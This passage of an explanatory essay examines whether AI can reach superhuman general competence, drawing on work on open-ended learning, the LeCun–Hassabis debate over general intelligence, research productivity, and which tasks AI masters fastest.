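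These theorems give equal weight to all possible worlds, and in almost all of those worlds the answers are as patternless as coin tosses. The actual world has patterns, such as the sun rising every day, so the theorems don't prove that general-purpose learning is impossible, although people sometimes cite them as proof. Solomonoff's weighting avoids that conclusion because it favours worlds with short descriptions.

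The theorems do establish that a learner can beat chance only by assuming something about the world, though the assumption may be very general. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks designed for images could also detect patterns in unrelated kinds of data, and that even untrained language models tend to generate simple sequences. Their results suggest that a preference for simplicity is useful across many fields, as Byrnes would expect. But this preference can't replace particular facts, because many of them follow no pattern a learner could use.

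### A learner much smaller than its world

AIXI has unlimited memory, but every real learner has to leave most things out. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that in many decision problems the world is so much larger than the learner that the learner can't observe all of it or store the best action for every situation. Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computers improve, partly because the world contains those computers too.

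An example shows why such a learner should never stop learning. Suppose a world produces 100 ones, then 100 zeros, then 100 ones again, forever, and a learner can remember only one digit. It will be right half the time if it always makes the same prediction, but 99% of the time if it remembers the latest digit and predicts that the next one will match. The world's rule never changes, but the learner is too small to store it, so it does best by adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. In 2007 Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver found the same advantage in a program that learned to play Go.

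The hypothesis is a claim about which problems are common, and it doesn't fit all of them. It fits the work of the shipping agent who has to ask every day which vessel has room, but not an endgame table, which needs no further updates. If the hypothesis is right about most useful work, a system would need to keep using its learning method for as long as the system operated.

### Defining open-ended learning

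Researchers have tried to define when learning can go on forever. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed that a system is open-ended if its output remains new and learnable to an observer. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system could keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They ask instead how much an agent must know to earn a given reward.

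Their setting is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each round an agent picks an action and receives a noisy reward that depends on hidden facts $\theta$. For an average reward of $\rho$, they define the "bit-equivalent" as

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A\,:\,\mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

where $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for action $A$, and $I(\theta; A)$ is the amount of information about $\theta$ that the choice of action reflects. $B_\rho$ is thus the least an agent has to know to do that well. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the bit-equivalent, averaged over the rounds so far, grows at least in proportion to their number.

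Zhu and Van Roy proved that the standard bandit problems are not open-ended. With 1,000 slot machines, about ten bits are enough to name the best one, so no level of reward requires more information than that. An infinite row of unrelated machines isn't open-ended either. After a million rounds an agent has tried at most a million machines, and naming the best of those takes about 20 bits. By the same reasoning, chess would not be open-ended if each complete strategy counted as one action, because there are only finitely many strategies. Yet a table for a single strategy could have more than $10^{40}$ entries, so a problem that isn't open-ended can still be far too large for anyone to finish.

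They also constructed a problem that passes. It can be pictured as a shopkeeper choosing from an endless catalogue. Stocking an average product loses 1 a day, but about 16% of products make a profit. Each day the shopkeeper stocks any finite set of products and sees only the total profit, with random noise added. Knowing the true value of 12 products and stocking only the profitable ones adds about 1 a day on average, and there are always more products to investigate. A modified version of a standard method called Thompson sampling succeeds here. The unmodified version breaks down because at every stage infinitely many untested products look as if they might be profitable.

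The proof assumes that the products' values are independent and never change, and that the shopkeeper's choices don't affect the catalogue. Learning that is open-ended by this definition may also bring little benefit. Zhu and Van Roy proved that learning is also open-ended in a version where each day is either a success or a failure. In that version, once the shopkeeper succeeds on 99% of days, unlimited further learning can raise that rate by at most one percentage point.

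The shopkeeper always knows what a product is and what counts as profit, but Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that truly open-ended AI would have to invent new concepts and new ways of judging them. They offer a definition and an argument but do not prove a theorem. They call a new concept "generative" if it shortens the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own definition, and if it makes some previously unsolvable problems solvable with a fixed amount of search.

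Naming a repeated block of instructions can make a search much shorter. Suppose solutions are sequences built from ten instructions, and a system can try a billion sequences. It can try every sequence of nine instructions but has almost no chance of finding a particular solution of 16. If that solution is a block of four instructions repeated four times, naming the block as an eleventh instruction shortens the solution to four instructions, and there are only $11^4 = 14{,}641$ sequences of that length.

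However, the formal definition has a flaw. Cao and Yang treat an unsolvable problem as having a solution of infinite length. If even one problem in the family was unsolvable before the new concept was introduced, the total length was infinite, so any finite total afterwards counts as a saving, even if the concept made every other solution longer. Counting savings only on problems that were already solvable would fix this.

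They ask whether a model trained without any mathematics could form a reusable concept of number from pictures of five apples and seven chairs, and they say that no current system does this. A 2019 study provides some evidence of a first step. Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder trained a network only to recognise objects, and found that some of its units had come to respond to particular numbers of dots. The network did not use number to solve new kinds of problem, which the definition requires.

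Judging a new concept may be harder than forming one, because the problems that would show its value may not exist until people start using it, as happened with entropy and the gene. A drug trial takes years, but its criteria for success are known in advance. Cao and Yang suggest that open-ended AI may need many exploring agents that keep seemingly useless ideas, much as curious researchers do.

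## What follows for claims of superhuman general competence

An AI system can outperform people without knowing everything or continuing to learn forever. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field people care about. AlphaFold is not an ASI by this definition because it is superhuman in only one field.

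The standard compares a superintelligence with an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The superintelligence would reliably do better than the group, in a tenth of the time or less. The date matters because people keep getting better tools, and with no limit on their technology, the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

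Nobody could run this comparison, since it would take 20,000 experts ten years, or 200,000 person-years, to work on a single problem. Famous old problems are a rough substitute. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge proved it with Claude's help. But Alpöge supplied some of the ideas, and proving one theorem is no evidence of competence in medicine or management.

### Neither omniscient nor omnipotent

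Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They list six kinds of limit:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | no signal travels faster than light, and erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules |
| Real time | a five-year drug trial takes five years unless a simulation can replace it |
| Physical manipulation | building a factory takes time, energy and materials |
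| Ignorance | forecasters cannot measure the whole atmosphere exactly |
| Complexity | some problems have no fast method that works in every case |
| Logic | no program can tell in every case whether a given program halts |

The list rarely settles whether a particular achievement is possible, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain (both examples from Genewein and colleagues). A hardness theorem, for instance, usually does not rule out good approximate answers.

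The limit on real time also conflicts with part of their own definition. If the experts' ten-year project includes a five-year trial that no simulation can replace, no system can finish the project in one year, as a tenfold speedup would require. A superintelligence could therefore be ten times faster only at tasks that consist mainly of thinking or whose experiments it can speed up.

### Mastery without superiority, and the reverse

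Some people reason that AI will master everything because there is only a finite amount to know. Heninger and Johnson trace a similar assumption to Laplace. If the world is as predictable as Laplace thought, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit its regularities to excel at any task.

This conclusion also requires that the system can obtain the relevant facts and work out what follows from them with the time and memory it has. In chess, the rules provide the relevant facts, but no system has yet been able to work out all that follows from them.

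Full mastery and superhuman performance also differ. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly, yet a careful adult will draw every game against it. Chess programs are far better than any human, although they have not mastered the game. Both games are finite, so whether a task is finite doesn't determine how far a program can surpass humans at it.

Heninger and Johnson's distinction between tasks that are too easy and tasks that are too hard is more useful here. AI will stay close to the human level at both kinds of task, even if it far exceeds people elsewhere. It may be difficult to tell in advance whether people do a task badly because it can't be done better or because people are poor at it.

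In political forecasting, for example, it was possible to do better than the experts, at least on shorter forecasts. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) describes a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, which suggested that nobody could do much better. Tetlock later ran a forecasting tournament with questions about the next few months, and the best amateurs reportedly beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. These amateurs' forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead.

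### Will AI stop at the frontier of human knowledge?

Finite knowledge can also seem to imply that AI will stop near the human level once it has learned what people know. The journalist Timothy B. Lee defended a version of this view in his November 2023 Understanding AI article, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He imagined a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would not give her a superhuman understanding, because they would contain little that she didn't already know. Lee suspected that, for the same reason, AI systems would level off around human performance on many tasks.

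The argument works only if reading is the only way to make progress. Physicists go beyond their textbooks by reasoning and experimenting, and this year's mathematical results show that AI systems can go beyond the published record by reasoning. Lee thought it entirely possible that AI would eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. He was mainly arguing against the idea that a single system would do so fast enough to take over the world.

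A system that did stop at the frontier would still know more than any person, since nobody is at the frontier of every field. Genewein and colleagues place such a system between AGI and ASI. Its owners could copy it along with everything it had learned, and the copies could share new experience much faster than people can. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI system is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that could afford to run one such system today could afford to run about 4,000 in six years. It is unclear how well thousands of copies would work together.

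It would also be strange for progress to stop at the human level. Sotala notes that human intelligence depends on biological constraints such as the size of the birth canal, the brain's energy use and the speed of nerve signals. Extra intelligence probably brings diminishing returns at some point, but there is no obvious reason for that point to coincide with the limits of human biology. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations rarely involve more than about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can have thousands of variables.

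### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

If knowledge is endless, superhuman general competence may look impossible, because no finite system could prepare for an unlimited number of tasks. This point was central to a public argument in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was about to leave his post as a leading AI researcher at Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough lines of play in memory.

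Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain is approximately a Turing machine, so in principle a system with its design could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, so he found it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

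LeCun and three co-authors replied in February with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant. Under real constraints, in their view, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they do not notice the rest because they cannot see their own blind spots.

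A simple count supports them. Suppose a system must learn a rule that gives a yes or no for every setting of 50 on-off switches. There are $2^{50}$ settings, and each can have either answer, so there are $2^{2^{50}}$ possible rules. A system that could store any one of them would need $2^{50}$ bits, or about 140 terabytes. With 100 switches, it would need about $10^{30}$ bits. No brain or computer could learn more than a tiny fraction of such rules. But almost all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that hardly anyone would want to learn.

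Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy must do badly if it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks, because the share for each task approaches zero. This would be right if the tasks had nothing in common, but many tasks can be done with the same method. A child who learns long multiplication can use it to solve any number of problems. A system can also wait until someone gives it a task before learning the details.

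Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform humans at anything important that humans do, and could also do useful things that humans can't. In practice that is close to what many people mean by superhuman general competence, so much of the disagreement is about the word "general". The two sides also differ on how to build such a system. Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialised systems and want to measure how quickly a system learns a new task. They consider definitions based on performance impossible to test, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

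In January both LeCun and Hassabis said the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called them "nowhere near" it, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the year's mathematical results came later. These results are strong evidence against low estimates of language models' mathematical ability, but weaker evidence about the models' versatility.

Heylighen gives another reason to think endless possibilities limit intelligence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{2000}$ possible 500-word answers, far too many for any computer to compare. A machine that had to list every obstacle to its plans, and the best way to remove each one, would never finish. Heylighen uses this argument against the idea of an AI that calculates which action best serves one fixed goal, and does not claim that the argument rules out superhuman skill. Language models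 often write good 500-word answers because they select only from continuations that training has made plausible.

### Can the lead keep growing?

If there is always more to discover, AI might keep moving further ahead of people without limit. This could happen only if later discoveries remained useful and the resources needed to make them grew no faster than the resources available. Either condition could fail even if there were always more to discover.

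A growing lead can be worth less and less. Lee's essay gives a rating of 3545 for Stockfish and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. The standard formula for the expected share of points is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(3545 - 2839)/400}} \approx 0.98$$

In a 100-game match, Stockfish would be expected to score about 98 points, though this is only a rough guide because humans and programs have separate rating lists. Further improvement could add at most about two points. Stockfish's rating could keep rising, but its results would change much only against stronger opponents.

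The cost of discoveries is the subject of a well-known study by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In an article for VoxEU, they compare ideas to oil. How much is left in the ground matters less than what it costs to extract. They measure that cost by splitting growth into two parts:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

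American productivity has grown no faster in recent decades than it did in the 1930s, although the effective number of researchers has increased more than twentyfold. By this measure, each researcher contributes less than a twentieth as much to the growth rate as in the 1930s. The same pattern appears in research on crop yields, heart disease and breast cancer.

Computer chips are the clearest case. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about every two years, so it doubled roughly 22 times over the period. If the number of researchers needed rose steadily, each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

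Suppose AI suddenly multiplied chip research by 1,000 and nothing else slowed it down. The next doubling in components per chip would take less than a day. But each doubling after that would take 14% longer than the one before, and after about 53 doublings the wait would be back to two years. Long before then, a chip would need more components than it has atoms. AI could therefore make progress far faster for a while and still run into a physical limit, even if ideas in general never ran out.

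Researchers disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, studied more than four decades of data on American firms. They found that the average number of patents for a given amount of research is rising, but that firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can file more of them by patenting smaller improvements.

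The answer affects forecasts about AI. EIG points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs more and better researchers, and AI could supply them. If Fort and colleagues are right, growth may be limited mainly by something else, such as how firms turn inventions into sales, and a large supply of AI researchers might raise growth less than expected.

Genewein and colleagues describe AI research as a race between growing resources and the growing amount of resources each advance requires. Each year, better hardware gives AI developers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, their spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third or less. Together, these multiply effective computing by about eleven a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. If each equal gain in ability needs ten times as much computing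 as the last, ability will rise by the same amount every year. If ability instead rises in proportion to computing, it will grow tenfold a year. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, or how long the growth in computing will last.

### What intelligence buys without new data

The inferences about finite and endless knowledge all leave open how much a system gains from thinking better without new facts. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence would help with a given task. Economists ask the same question about labour or land. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

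Amodei expects the returns to greater intelligence to depend on the task. He rejects both the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Most of the obstacles he lists resemble those of Genewein and colleagues, but he adds human constraints, such as laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. In particle physics, where data is scarce, he thinks greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

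A simple formula shows how waiting limits the gains. If a project involves $a$ years of thinking and $b$ years of waiting, a system that thinks $s$ times as fast finishes in

$$T = \frac{a}{s} + b$$

However large $s$ becomes, the project still takes at least $b$ years. The lung drug rentosertib took about 18 months to design and may need another decade before approval. In that case, an AI that designed it instantly would have reduced the total from about 11.5 years to 10.

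Greater intelligence can also reduce the waiting. Better-chosen drugs would fail less often, and Amodei hopes AI will invent laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

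His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists now use to edit genes. They had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see they could adapt it for this. The delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because biologists did not show by experiment that CRISPR was a defence system until 2007. A cleverer reader of the literature might have guessed its function earlier but would still have had to test the guess. As the head of an AI company, Amodei also has an interest in high estimates of what AI can achieve.

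Lee is more doubtful about how much thinking can achieve without trials. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament, and new businesses often learn what customers want only by trying to sell them something. Lee put this objection to Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose a design less sensitive to unknown details, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. That would reduce the number of trials, but the designer would have to know which details matter.

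Lee also applies Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge to AI, since much valuable knowledge is private. Computing power can serve any purpose, but deep knowledge of French literature won't help anyone design a rocket. He therefore expected there to be many AI systems with different strengths, and he expected the best one for rockets to come from a rocket company or one of its partners.

The strongest general-purpose models now answer difficult questions in law, health and engineering, so one system can hold a great deal of published knowledge from unrelated fields. This counts against part of the argument. Lee's point about private knowledge is harder to answer. A general-purpose model could use a rocket company's test data if the company granted access, but it can't derive the results of past tests it has never seen. The owners of private knowledge can decide who gets it, and Lee expects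 armies and weapons manufacturers to keep theirs from a hostile AI.

### Uneven progress and cheap checking

In 2016, Sotala looked at how people become experts to predict which fields AI could master fastest. Practice helps only if the learner finds out what went wrong. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants did well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and stockbrokers did badly. Weather forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Parole officers handle cases that differ from one another and may never find out whether a decision was a mistake.

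Feedback can come from existing records as well as new experience. Chess players improve by studying old games, guessing each of a grandmaster's moves before looking it up. Sotala concluded that an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without contact with the outside world, whereas physics would probably need new experiments. Ten years later, AI has its most impressive results in mathematics and software. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security holes in Linux, and that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another language in under two weeks.

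| Task | How to check an answer | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | run a proof checker | AI has proved results that specialists had sought for decades |
| Finding security holes | try the attack on a test machine | AI has found nearly a thousand in Linux |
| Recalling obscure published facts | look them up | the best model gets 68% right on a hard test |
| Predicting a protein's shape | determine it in a laboratory | often close to experimental accuracy |
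| Choosing a protein for a drug to block | run clinical trials for years | an average success rate in a 2024 review |
| Posing fruitful mathematical questions | see what other mathematicians make of them | no agreed test |

The first two tasks and the last two fit the idea that AI does best where answers are easy to check, but the middle two don't. A published fact is quick to look up, but a model without a search engine cannot find it by trial and error. Determining a protein's shape in a laboratory is slow and expensive, yet AlphaFold succeeded because it could learn from shapes that biologists had already determined. In general, AI's success depends more on having a large supply of correct answers to learn from, which can come from easy checking or from decades of earlier research.

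How easily answers can be checked also affects what people can find out about AI. A computer can confirm an AI system's proof of a theorem at once, but if a system were already better than any mathematician at choosing questions, it might take years for anyone to be sure. Companies also have commercial reasons to work on tasks where success is easy to demonstrate. The table may therefore exaggerate how far AI lags behind in fields where good answers are hard to recognise.

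Other weaknesses have less to do with checking. Genewein and colleagues report that current models still have trouble learning continually, handling very long material and making robust plans. An assistant that forgets what a customer told it last month has a memory problem, even if every mistake is caught the same day. In December 2025, LeCun gave the example of physical skill, saying that computers had mastered calculus decades earlier but robots still could not do what any cat can.

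In the professions at the bottom of Shanteau's list, "superhuman" is a modest standard, because a system could be slightly better than the average parole officer and still make poor decisions. Much better decisions might be impossible, or they might require feedback that is missing but could be collected. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition before modern meteorology, but in 1992 Shanteau listed forecasters among the professions that perform well.
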